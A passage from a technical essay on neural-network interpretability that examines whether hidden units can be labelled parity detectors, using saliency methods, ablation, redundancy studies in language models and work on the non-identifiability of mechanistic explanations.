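For an on-off unit, the simplest version is the unit's *sensitivity* on a string, which is how many of the four possible single-bit flips change the unit's value. Every flip changes parity, so p has a sensitivity of 4 on all sixteen strings. The "at least two" unit, h₂, changes only when the number of on bits moves between one and two. Three flips do this on each of the four strings with one bit on, and two flips do on each of the six strings with two bits on. Its average sensitivity is therefore (4 × 3 + 6 × 2)/16 = 1.5.

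We can also keep the sign of the change, which shows whether switching a bit on raises or lowers the unit's value. The last column of the table gives the average signed change over all eight settings of the other three bits. We calculated all the figures directly.

| Unit | Average sensitivity | Range over the sixteen strings | Average signed effect of a bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| q | 3.5 | 0 to 4 | +0.125 |
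| x | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| h₂ or h₃ | 1.5 | 0 to 3 | +0.375 |
| h₁ or h₄ | 0.5 | 0 to 4 | +0.125 |

Only parity and its inverse have a sensitivity of 4 on every four-bit string. If we start from 0000 and change one bit at a time to 1, the unit's value must change at every step, so it alternates with the number of 1s. On four bits, this test adds nothing to the full activation profile. It is more useful for long strings, where a single flip that leaves the unit's value unchanged is enough to refute the label.

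Sensitivity also can't identify the mechanism, because it is the same for p and p′. The outputs of all four test networks also have a sensitivity of 4 on every string, even in the count network, which has no parity unit. Measuring how the input bits affect the output therefore tests the network's behaviour, not the role of any hidden unit.

The signed effects show how parity differs from counting. Switching a bit on raises p when an even number of the other bits are on, and lowers it when an odd number are. For a count unit, switching a bit on never lowers the value, which is why the average effect is positive.

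Most saliency methods use gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change in an input, instead of flips. They require a rule for what the unit does between the allowed input values. Suppose that an "on" bit is −1, an "off" bit is 1, and the unit multiplies the four values:

y = x₁x₂x₃x₄.

The product x₁x₂x₃x₄ is 1 when the number of −1s is even and −1 when it is odd. Its gradient with respect to any one bit is the product of the other three, which is always 1 or −1. The gradient therefore has the same size for every bit on every string, as we would expect for parity.

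*Integrated gradients* is a method that adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input. With all four values at zero as the baseline, the share of the output it assigns to bit i is

xᵢ ∫₀¹ α³ ∏_{j≠i} xⱼ dα = y/4.

Each bit gets a quarter of the output, which is a fair description of a function in which all four bits matter equally.

### How saliency misleads

These results depend on the choice of multiplication. The cosine unit of Claret and colleagues has the activation cos(πk) when k bits are on, which equals y on every string. But its gradient is proportional to sin(πk), which is zero for every whole number k, so a gradient map of this parity detector would be blank on all sixteen strings.

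Integrated gradients also gives different results for the two units. On the string 1000, coded as −1, 1, 1, 1, it assigns −0.25 to each bit for the multiplying unit. For the cosine unit, the same baseline gives +1 to the bit that is on and −1 to each of the others. The arithmetic is correct in both cases. The two functions agree on every possible string but differ at the fractional values in between, which the network never receives.

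*Saturation* causes a similar problem in ordinary units. Suppose we replace the step in p with a steep logistic function, giving an activation of 1/(1 + e^(−20(s − 0.5))). When s = 1, the activation is almost exactly 1 and its gradient with respect to s is only about 0.0009, yet changing s to 0 would reduce the activation to almost 0. The more sharply a unit separates odd from even, the smaller its gradients on ordinary strings may be.

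Averaging can also remove the evidence. The average signed effect of each bit on p is zero, the same as for a unit with no connection to the input. Parity depends entirely on how the bits combine, so each bit's positive and negative effects cancel when averaged. For q, the average is +0.125 for every bit, the same as for h₁, although q is nearly a parity detector and h₁ only indicates whether any bit is on. Averaging absolute values avoids the cancellation but loses the reversals of direction that distinguish parity from counting.

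A more basic problem is that some saliency maps depend little on what the network has learned. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, cites a 2018 test by Adebayo and colleagues, who randomised a network's layers step by step and tracked how the maps changed. Hao takes that work as evidence that some methods can be insensitive to the model's behaviour. If a map looks much the same after the weights are randomised, it can't be evidence for a mechanism that training produced.

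Like the four test networks here, the networks in Hao's experiments were built by hand, because when a saliency map of a trained network looks wrong, we often can't tell whether the map or our idea of the network is at fault. Hao built four LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, that solved their tasks perfectly by known methods. One counted whether a string had more a's than b's. Two others looked for certain pairs of letters in order, such as an a with a b somewhere after it, one using counters and the other moving between a fixed set of states as it read each letter. The fourth predicted the next closing bracket by keeping track of the open ones.

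Hao then applied five methods: plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, *occlusion* (replacing a letter with zeros) and *layer-wise relevance propagation* (dividing the output score backwards through the layers). None gave the expected maps on every network. Plain gradients did worst. They scored every letter zero on the counting task because the network treats a and b as equal and opposite, so the two parts of each letter's score cancelled.

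For the letter-pair networks, Hao had a program repeatedly delete the letter with the highest score until the string contained none of the pairs, then measured how much of the string had been deleted. Better maps should require fewer deletions.

| Method | Counter network: % of string deleted | State network: % of string deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Plain gradients | 97.8 | 96.0 |
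| Gradients times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Relevance propagation | 64.3 | 96.0 |

Random deletion removed 96.1 per cent of the string on average, and the best possible choices removed 42.7 per cent. Integrated gradients therefore performed close to the best possible on one network and little better than random on the other, although both networks give the same answer to every string. A researcher with a trained network does not know in advance which kind it is.

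Hao also found that making the counting network more accurate could make its maps worse. As the LSTM's gates (the units that control what it stores) became more saturated, its accuracy on the test strings rose from 90.1 to 100 per cent. Over the same range, relevance propagation gave more blank maps for opening stretches with equal numbers of a's and b's, up from 0.2 to 99.8 per cent of examples.

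Hao's standard for a correct map is disputable because it comes mostly from the task. For the pair "ab", Hao expects both letters to have a score. Relevance propagation gave the first letter no positive score in the counter network, and Hao explains that this letter doesn't raise the counters that determine the answer. A defender of relevance propagation could say that the map correctly reflected the mechanism. But this defence requires already knowing the mechanism, which is what a researcher studying a trained network is trying to find out.

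### The weights of a trained parity network

*Zoom In* and its successors explain units that respond to a visual feature. The closest trained example for parity is in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, which studies networks with 40 input bits, only three of which determine the answer. Each network had one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units and was trained on 1,000 strings. At first it got the training strings right but did little better than chance on new ones. Much later in training, its accuracy on new strings jumped to 100 per cent, a delayed improvement known as *grokking*.

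To find the units responsible, the researchers removed those with the smallest incoming weights until removing more would have changed the network's predictions. This left a large set of units before the jump but only a few afterwards. These few units' incoming weights had grown rapidly around the time of the jump, while those of most other units shrank towards zero. In five training runs, the final sets contained 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 units.

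These sizes match two constructions in the paper. In the eight-unit version, each of the eight patterns of the three relevant bits has its own unit, and the network adds the units for one parity and subtracts those for the other. If each bit is coded as −1 or 1 and parity is the product of the bits, the units in the six-unit version are on for the following patterns.

| Unit | Patterns of the three relevant bits that turn it on | Output weight |
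|---|---|---|
| 1 | Third bit is 1, and at least one of the first two is −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1, −1, 1 | +10 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | +10 |
| 4 | Third bit is −1, and the first is 1 or the second is −1 | −1 |
| 5 | −1, 1, −1 | +10 |
| 6 | 1, −1, −1 | +10 |

Units 2, 3, 5 and 6 each respond to one of the four patterns whose product is 1. Units 1 and 4 make the output negative for the other four patterns. They are also active for two of the patterns whose product is 1, but there the +10 weight outweighs their contribution. Checking all eight patterns confirms that the output always has the right sign.

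None of these six units is a parity detector. Direct calculation shows that each matches parity or its inverse on 5 of the 8 patterns, fewer than the 6 that a majority unit matches. The trained units are not parity detectors either, whatever they encode, because each is a ReLU unit that receives the bits directly, and such a unit cannot compute parity.

It is less certain what the trained units do encode. *A Tale of Two Circuits* infers from the number of units that the networks may use one of the two pattern-matching schemes, but calls this speculation. A six-unit set could instead contain the four-unit counting solution with some units duplicated. The signs of the weights could help distinguish these possibilities. In the counting solution, every unit that depends on the input gives the three relevant bits equal weights, so all three weights have the same sign. In the six-unit scheme, five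 of the six units have weights with mixed signs.

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) develop this approach more generally by classifying weights and biases by sign. They report complete explanations of several small trained networks that compute logical expressions. Individual neurons were hard to interpret because features shared them, so reading the weights did not give each neuron a single label.

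### Networks that are still too large to explain

The main objection to requiring the weights to explain the response is that the method doesn't scale. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve units but spent months. Units that respond to several unrelated things make the task much harder. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

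A supporter can reply that the objection doesn't apply to four-bit parity, because we can check every weight and every input. Knowing the weights can also reduce the number of cases to check in larger networks. Twenty bits give 1,048,576 strings, but if every count unit gives each bit the same weight, only the 21 possible counts matter. The networks with 40 bits have about 1.1 trillion possible strings, but if the hidden units had zero weight on the 37 irrelevant bits, the eight patterns of the other three bits would cover them all. Trained weights on the irrelevant bits are likely to be small instead of exactly zero, so a proof would also have to show that their combined effect can never change the answer.

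This reply works only when the weights have a simple structure. ARC, an AI alignment research organisation, released a collection of trained networks called AlgZoo in 2026 to show how quickly the difficulty grows. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights and biases) and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

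ARC's strict standard for understanding requires an explanation to let a researcher estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, rather than just running it on examples. ARC also measures in bits how much the explanation leaves to coincidence, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. A full explanation should leave no more surprise than training put into the network by selecting its weights.

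For a network with ten parameters, ARC divided the possible inputs into regions where the output follows a simple formula and checked each region. This explained an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 using around 40 bits, which ARC considers a full understanding. The same approach fails for deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially. Explaining parity by checking every string has the same weakness. The single-carrier design extended to 20 bits needs fewer than 500 weights and biases, so a list of more than a million correct answers would be far longer than the network it is meant to explain.

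The network that ARC could not fully explain has 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons, and is 95.3 per cent accurate on sequences of ten numbers. From the weights, ARC worked out approximately what five of the neurons compute. One, for example, leaves out one number, finds the largest of the rest, and subtracts the most recent number from it. Most of the other eleven have too many strong connections for this approach, and the errors in the approximations grow as the neurons become more complex. ARC also used what it had learned to build a network by hand that scored 99 per cent, but it has not matched most of the trained network's neurons with neurons in the hand-built one. Researchers can therefore write a network that does a task without knowing how the trained one does it, which is a reason for caution about the hand-written curve circuit.

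ARC's standard is stricter than the label "parity detector" requires. A researcher can explain one unit from its incoming and outgoing connections while much of the network remains unexplained, as ARC did for some of the neurons in the larger network. But even one unit can be hard to explain if the units that feed it have no clear meaning. A reader commenting on ARC's post reported a simple formula that accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in the activity of four of the neurons, but could only partly explain how the weights produced that activity.

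## The view that single units are the wrong thing to label

Each test so far starts by picking out one hidden unit, which some researchers think is a mistake. A network can spread a piece of information over many units or store several copies of it. A unit whose activity is easy to read may then be just one of many that carry the information, or a side effect of training that the network doesn't need. These researchers would instead label a group of units or a direction that combines several of them.

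No hidden unit in the count network has a correlation with parity stronger than 0.40, but the alternating sum s = h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄ equals parity on all sixteen strings. A search through single units would therefore miss the parity signal that the four units contain together.

We can intervene on this signal much as we would on a unit. To set s to its value on a donor string, we add a quarter of the required change to h₁ and h₃ and subtract a quarter from h₂ and h₄. By direct calculation, the network then outputs the donor's parity on all 256 pairs. Setting s to zero in the same way leaves 8 of the 16 answers correct. We can also remove the count (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄) by subtracting the average of the four activations from each of them. This leaves s unchanged, so all 16 answers stay correct, and the output uses the layer only for parity even though every hidden unit is a count unit.

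The network itself computes the weighted sum that equals parity, since the output's weights on the four units are +1, −1, +1 and −1. This answers a defender of single units, who can object that such directions are easy to find because some weighted sum of units may equal parity even in an untrained layer.

### Training networks without selective units

In an early experiment supporting this view, Leavitt and Morcos tested whether image classifiers need *class-selective* neurons, which respond mainly to one kind of image, such as cats. They describe the experiment in *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* (Facebook AI, 2020). They added a term to the training objective that either rewarded or penalised selectivity, with one parameter to control its strength, and compared the accuracy of the resulting networks with that of normally trained ones.

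Penalising selectivity in ResNet18, a standard image network, raised its test accuracy on the Tiny ImageNet photo collection by over 2 per cent, while rewarding selectivity quickly lowered it. Networks with less selective neurons were also more robust to blur and noise, but more vulnerable to images deliberately altered to cause errors. Leavitt and Morcos compare studying selective neurons to studying a car's exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but doesn't propel the car.

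The experiment shows that a network can learn to classify images without strongly selective neurons, but a normally trained network may still use the ones it has. Similarly, the count network answers every string correctly without a parity unit, but the single-carrier network still fails when we remove p. Facebook AI also mentions that earlier studies had conflicting results on whether selective neurons matter, and leaves open why networks learn selectivity if they don't need it.

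### Two copies of one parity unit

The duplicate network, whose output is "odd" if either p₁ or p₂ is on, shows more directly how a single-unit test can mislead. The table compares it with a *voting network*, which has five copies of p and outputs "odd" when at least three are on. We calculated all the figures directly. When the test replaces several copies at once, their new values all come from the same string.

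| Network | Copies changed | Correct answers with the copies at zero (of 16) | Average correct with resampled values (of 16) | Swaps that give the donor's parity (of 256) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | one | 16 | 12 | 192 |
| Duplicate | both | 8 | 8 | 256 |
| Voting | one or two | 16 | 16 | 128 |
| Voting | three or more | 8 | 8 | 256 |

Setting p₁ to zero doesn't change any of the network's answers because p₂ still turns the output on for every odd string. Setting both to zero makes the network classify every string as even.

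The total is 192 because odd and even donors have different effects. An odd donor turns the swapped copy on, which makes the output "odd" for all 16 receivers, so the 8 odd donors give 128 successes. An even donor turns the swapped copy off, but the other copy still follows the receiver. The output is then "even" only for the 8 even receivers, so the 8 even donors give another 64.

So p₁ can make the network answer "odd" but not "even". Zero ablation misses this influence because it only turns the unit off. If we held p₁ at 1 instead, the network would answer "odd" every time and get 8 strings right. Resampled ablation turns the unit on for half the draws, so it lowers the average to 12.

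The voting network is harder to diagnose because removing or swapping one copy gives exactly the same results as removing or swapping p in the bystander network, where the output doesn't depend on p at all. We can tell the networks apart because each copy in the voting network has a nonzero weight to the output, and because removing a copy matters once two others are gone. In the bystander network, removing p makes no difference whatever else we have removed.

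A failed single-unit ablation therefore refutes the claim that the network needs p₁, but not the claim that p₁ encodes parity. We can still call p₁ *a* parity detector, but not *the* parity detector, which would suggest the network has no other.

Checking for this kind of redundancy can require a lot of computation. Six units have 64 possible combinations to remove, but a layer of 100 units has about 10³⁰, so researchers need some way of choosing which units to remove together.

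### Redundancy in language models

One approach is to remove a direction, which takes the same information out of all the units in a layer at once. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* did this for the distinction between function words and content words. As described earlier, removing one readable unit barely mattered, but removing the direction did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. For the direction of a second readable unit, which responds to sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

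Each unit in this model takes two values between 0 and 1, A and B, and combines them as "A and B" or "A and not B". Reversing the first unit's B value also barely changed the predictions, so the choice of replacement value isn't the only reason for the weak result.

These ratios probably overstate how precisely the directions match their labels, because most random directions contain little that the model uses and are therefore a weak baseline. Where the damage occurs is more informative. Removing the function-word direction did only 1.6 times as much damage at function words as elsewhere, which suggests that it also carries other information. The sentence-boundary label has better support, since removing that direction did 4.2 times as much damage at sentence boundaries as elsewhere.

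The same model shows redundancy between layers. Removing the logical units from one layer at a time raised the loss by a total of about 3.5 nats, but removing them from every layer at once raised it by 5.16. We would expect this if the layers can partly compensate for each other, just as removing either p₁ or p₂ alone does no harm but removing both ruins the network. However, removing the same number of ordinary units from every layer raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so most of the joint effect is not specific to the logical units.

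Networks of these units also spread the work across many units when the task is parity itself. A single unit of this kind could compute the XOR of two raw bits, with A on when at least one bit is on and B on when at most one is. But in 15 training runs on strings of seven to nine bits, the share of units that meaningfully used both of their inputs rose from 0.6 to 47.5 per cent when the network learned the task.

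Another approach is to look for groups of neurons that work together. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) estimated which neurons in Llama-3.1-8B most influenced the next word for each of ten million pieces of text. They did this by multiplying each neuron's activation by its gradient. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than chance would predict, and used the links to divide the neurons into what they call *communities*.

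One community consists of six neurons, each in a different layer, that together raise the probability of a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues removed neurons and measured the change in the model's predictions with *KL divergence*, which is zero when every possible next word keeps its original probability. Removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99. The figure was only 0.053 when they instead kept those six, along with four neurons that rank among the most influential for more than 20 per cent of prompts, and removed the rest of the roughly 86,000 neurons in those layers.

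They then tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts, with the rest of the neurons in those layers still removed.

| Community neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron alone produces most of the community's effect, but removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". It resembles the voting network above, except that the neurons have unequal influence and the predictions get worse gradually as neurons are removed, instead of failing once a fixed number are gone. A researcher who removed these neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

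Redundancy is not universal, though. In a community that copies words from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. It is much easier to justify labeling that neuron individually, at least as necessary for the copying.

The method also explains only some of what the model does. On 10.3 per cent of new prompts, at least one community was both necessary and sufficient for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3 per cent for a random baseline. Labelling groups instead of units helps with redundancy, but it doesn't by itself solve the problem of choosing the right label. Shilov and colleagues had a language model assign communities to broad types of behaviour, and they warn that these labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

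### How a recurrent network keeps track of parity

A recurrent network that computes the parity of a string one bit at a time has to keep the parity of the bits read so far in its hidden units. The simplest method needs two states, odd and even. A 1 switches the state, and a 0 leaves it unchanged. A natural candidate for a parity detector is a single unit that is on in the odd state and off in the even state.

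In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) treated the activations of all the hidden units together as the state, rather than looking for a single parity detector. They trained a network of 100 ReLU units on every string of up to ten bits. Networks trained on such short strings can learn to give the right parity for strings of up to 10,000 bits, the longest tested.

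They recorded the hidden activations after each string at different stages of training, and treated strings that led to the same activations as sharing a state. The network started with small weights, so it had only a few states at first. The states then multiplied until each training string had its own, which meant the network had in effect memorised the answers. For a complete set of strings of up to ten bits, that is 2,047 states, counting the empty string. As the training error reached zero, states began to merge, and eventually every new bit led to an existing state. From then on, the network could handle strings of any length.

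Van Rossem and Saxe explain the mergers by the fact that similar hidden activations produce similar outputs. If two strings need the same answers from now on, training can reduce the error on one by moving its activations closer to those of the other. In their simplified model, the final squared distance between the two sets of activations is

D = u/2 + √(u²/4 + v²).

Here v measures how much the correct outputs differ when the same further bits follow both strings, and u is the initial squared distance minus an amount that grows with the number of such continuations in the training data. Two strings of the same parity always have the same correct outputs after the same further bits, so v is zero. If u is zero or negative, D is then also zero and the states merge. For strings of opposite parity, v is greater than zero, so D is too, and the states stay apart.

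The model covers only pairs of strings whose activations are already close, and it leaves out much of what happens in training. Its main prediction still held up well, since all 103,460 pairs that merged needed the same outputs from then on. However, many pairs that could have merged did not, especially pairs that included a short string.

As a result, the trained network kept far more than two states. It still computed the same thing as the two-state method, which van Rossem and Saxe showed by combining the states that always led to the same answers. Several patterns of activity therefore represented "odd so far", and a unit could be high in some of them and low in others without causing a mistake.

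This doesn't prove that the network had no parity unit, since the analysis covered whole patterns of activity rather than individual units. The swap experiments by He and colleagues are better evidence on that point. In those networks, two or three units usually carried the running parity and one alone never did, so a single-unit label would be wrong even though the group was very small.

### The case for keeping individual neurons

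Many researchers have moved from neurons to learned features, which methods such as sparse autoencoders find in combinations of neurons, usually because they believe individual neurons are hard to interpret. Explanations in terms of neurons also seemed to need far more parts than explanations in terms of features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons treated neurons unfairly.

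Earlier comparisons of neurons with learned features measured a layer's output after its last set of weights had mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons' activations before this mixing, where the activation function is applied to each neuron separately. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the number of parts needed by a factor of about 100. A better method of estimating each neuron's influence removed the remaining gap between neurons and learned features.

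About 200 neurons were then enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form when every other neuron in these layers was fixed at its average. Fixing those 200 instead removed nearly all of the preference.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. From 257 influential neurons, they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the groups changed the model's answer, but changing the "state" group did not. On most of 50 similar questions, varying the activation of one "say a capital" neuron could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

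This answers part of the objection, because a researcher doesn't have to abandon neurons for directions if neurons give explanations as compact as learned features do. It is much weaker evidence that a single neuron is the right thing to label, since a circuit of 200 neurons is still a group. Arora and colleagues say that thorough circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The capital neuron is a better case for a single-unit label, but changing its activation shows only that it can control the answer. Other neurons may have the same role.

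Both sides could therefore accept much of the same evidence. The experiments with directions and communities are evidence against requiring every important property to have exactly one unit, but they are compatible with saying that a given unit computes something definite, as p₁ does whether or not p₂ exists.

### Even and odd numbers in language models

Language models also contain neurons that respond to arithmetic patterns, including remainders. A neuron that detects whether a number is even or odd would be a remainder neuron for division by two. This kind of parity differs from the one in the test networks because it depends only on a number's last digit, while the parity of a string depends on every bit. But the sum of two numbers is odd exactly when one is odd and the other is even, so working out whether the sum is odd is the XOR problem again.

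Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for neurons that three Llama-3 models use for the same calculation written as an equation, as code and as a word problem. They classified the shared neurons by the patterns they matched. For addition written as equations, the largest model had 596 neurons that favoured answers with a particular remainder, 17 that responded to the remainder of one of the numbers being added, and 22 that responded to the remainders of both. A neuron could belong to more than one class.

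These counts combine all divisors, so they don't show that any of the neurons distinguish even from odd. For example, a neuron that favours answers ending in 7 responds to the remainder after division by ten. The standard for a match was also fairly loose, a score of 0.6, but an exact claim about parity would need every case to fit.

The experiments tested what these neurons do in large groups. Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activations from a correct calculation into a failed attempt at the same calculation in another format. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. As with swapping both copies in the duplicate network, the group controls the answer, but the experiment doesn't show what each member contributes. The copied activations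 may also have included the answer itself, since they came from the last position in the prompt, where a simple classifier could already read the answer in the later layers.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses the word "parity" more explicitly. Goodfire trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, a separate network that imitates the layers of GPT-2 Small using many learned features, and then examined which features influenced the model's completion of "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".

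One feature, number 399423, raised the scores of even years and lowered those of odd years when the first year was odd. It was the sixth most influential of 146 features on the answer "20". But in the texts that activated it most strongly, which were not about numbers, it responded just before the second half of a contrast, such as on "and" in "pros and cons" and "or" in "right or wrong". Goodfire uses "abstract parity feature" to mean a feature that represents opposition in general, with odd and even numbers as a special case.

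This result doesn't show that a hidden unit detects parity. The feature belongs to the transcoder and is not one of GPT-2's own neurons. Its activation can't be negative, and it always pushes the model's scores in the same direction, so the feature that promotes even years after odd ones can't also promote odd years after even ones. A general rule of "choose the opposite parity" would need at least one more feature. Goodfire's evidence for the broader label is a chart of the feature's effects on years and a set of texts that activate it strongly. "Something that contrasts with what came before" fits those texts better than "parity" does, and the years could be just one case where the model predicts a contrast.

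## The view that no set of tests picks out one mechanism

Most researchers who disagree about whether to label units, groups or directions still assume that enough evidence would show how a given network computes parity. A more sceptical view is that several incompatible explanations of the same network can pass every accepted test. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if, under the model's assumptions, only one set of parameter values fits the data. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that passes all the accepted tests.

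The strongest evidence for the sceptical view comes from a network that computes two-bit parity (XOR). Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained the network for *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output, and was small enough for them to enumerate explanations instead of looking for a single good one.

### Counting the explanations of an XOR network

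An explanation in this sense specifies the algorithm the network runs and where in the network each step happens. Researchers can look for either one first.

In the *where-then-what* strategy, they first find a *circuit*, a subset of the units and connections that still gives the right answers after they delete everything else. They then interpret each unit in the circuit, in this case as a logic gate such as AND or OR. To do so, they choose a boundary and count activations above it as 1 and activations below it as 0. The interpretation is a *consistent mapping* if

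τ(f(e)) = g(τ(e)),

where e is the activations of the earlier units that feed the unit, f is the network's own calculation, τ converts activations to 0 or 1, and g is the proposed gate. In other words, running the network and then reading the unit must give the same result as reading the earlier units and then applying the gate.

In the *what-then-where* strategy, researchers start with an algorithm, such as "at least one bit is on, but not both", and look for units that hold its intermediate results. An assignment of results to units passes if swapping the units' values always has the effect that the algorithm implies.

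Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent mappings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. With the other strategy, they tried only two algorithms, which both had perfect swap scores and together had 159 successful placements. They consider most of these explanations incompatible with one another.

Counting circuits makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by one connection, and a circuit that works alone may be only part of what the intact network uses. In the duplicate network, for example, keeping p₁, p₂ or both gives three circuits that each answer all sixteen strings correctly. These three circuits don't leave the real mechanism in doubt, because the network contains both copies. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter requirement that would help here, which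 is that an explanation must justify what it leaves out.

The hundreds of mappings per circuit are harder to dismiss, since they assign different gates to the same units.

### One unit, two logic gates

Méloux and colleagues list all 24 mappings of one circuit in a second XOR network of the same size. The circuit has two units in the first hidden layer, a₁ and a₂, and two in the second, b₁ and b₂. Each unit has two possible boundaries. The table shows which inputs count as "on" for each boundary and expresses the second-layer gates in terms of the original two bits. NAND means "not both" and NOR means "neither".

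| Unit | Lower boundary | Inputs above it | Higher boundary | Inputs above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | −0.003 | 00, 10, 01 (NAND) | 0.321 | 00 (NOR) |
| a₂ | 0.230 | 00, 10, 01 (NAND) | 0.693 | 00 (NOR) |
| b₁ | 0.151 | 00, 11 (even parity) | 0.397 | 11 (AND) |
| b₂ | 0.777 | 00, 10, 01 (NAND) | 0.987 | 10, 01 (XOR) |

The activation of a₁ is highest on 00, lower on 10 and 01, and lowest on 11. A boundary at −0.003 groups 10 and 01 with 00, which makes a₁ a NAND gate. A boundary at 0.321 groups them with 11, which makes it a NOR gate.

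The unit b₂ has the same ambiguity, and one of its labels is "parity detector". Its activation is highest on the two odd strings, lower on 00 and lowest on 11. Two researchers could agree on all these activations and still disagree over whether to call b₂ an XOR unit or a NAND unit. It tracks parity but, like the graded unit discussed earlier, has different activations for 00 and 11, which have the same parity.

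Across the four inputs, the 24 mappings contain only six different assignments of on and off values to the units. Each assignment appears four times because several gate names fit it. For instance, if a₁ is NAND and a₂ is NOR, then b₂ with its lower boundary could be "a₁ or a₂" or a copy of a₁. These gates differ only when a₁ is off and a₂ is on, which never happens on an ordinary input. A researcher could create that combination by giving a₁ its value on 11 and a₂ its value on 00, then check whether b₂ comes on.

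There is similar duplication among the algorithms. Four of the 56 XOR formulas that Méloux and colleagues tested on this network had perfect swap scores. These four form two pairs. The formulas in each pair are rewordings of each other, like "at least one bit is on, but not both" and "it is not the case that both are on or neither is", and they use the same units with "on" and "off" reversed. The difference between the pairs is more serious, because in only one of them does a second-layer unit hold the XOR as an intermediate result.

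So some of the enormous counts come from differences in naming. But one circuit still has six assignments rather than one, and this network had 59 working circuits.

### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues trained networks with two to five units in each hidden layer and found that the number of explanations grew quickly with network size. Among networks with at least one explanation, the median number found through circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number found by starting with algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one explanation found through circuits, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one found by starting with algorithms. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the search covered only circuits that omitted more than 30 per cent of the network.

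Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates, as we would expect if a network with less spare capacity has fewer ways to compute each gate. Adding noise to the inputs during training cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of mappings per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Training to a very low error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Networks with random weights that happened to compute a logic gate also had several explanations, so training is not the only source of the problem.

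Enumerating every circuit in a large network is impossible, but a partial search can still find more than one that works. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, then searched only its last few layers, which had three units each. They found 3,209 circuits there, any of which forms a working circuit for the whole network when joined to the intact earlier layers. This is good evidence that larger networks also have multiple working circuits, but it doesn't show how many of those circuits implement different algorithms.

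### A parity network and a chain that copies

He and colleagues ask what a researcher can establish about a mechanism from a finite number of experiments. In one of their examples, two networks behave the same way, but only one contains parity units.

The first is a recurrent network with four units. At each update, every unit takes the parity of the other three, with occasional errors. The input is the starting value of unit 1, and the output is its value two updates later. If "on" is −1 and "off" is 1, parity is a product, so without errors the output would be

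(s₁s₃s₄)(s₁s₂s₄)(s₁s₂s₃) = s₁³s₂²s₃²s₄² = s₁,

where s₁ to s₄ are the starting values. Those of units 2, 3 and 4 each appear twice and cancel, so a network made entirely of parity units copies a single bit. The four units are correct between 78 and 85 per cent of the time, and their errors combine so that the output matches the input 57.8 per cent of the time.

The second network is a chain with no parity units. Each unit after the first copies the one before it with 69.7 per cent reliability, and the output is unit 3 after two updates. Its output also matches the input 57.8 per cent of the time, and the two networks have identical output probabilities from all sixteen starting states. He and colleagues prove more generally that, for any recurrent network of noisy on-off units that update independently, and any chosen delay, some feed-forward network behaves the same way at that delay.

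No number of trials at a delay of two updates can therefore show whether the network contains parity units. Trials at a delay of one or three updates can, because the outputs differ then. Recording one unit inside the network after the first update also gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network in about 17 trials, even with a sensor that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Recording all four units takes about four trials.

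He and colleagues also prove how much evidence a claim about a mechanism requires. Let D* be the average information per trial that separates the true mechanism from the closest one that would make the claim false, using the best available mix of experiments. If D* is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim. If it is positive, a researcher who accepts a probability α of wrongly asserting the claim needs on average at least

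log(1/α) / D*

trials. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.1, that is about 30. He and colleagues describe a procedure that approaches this minimum as α becomes smaller.

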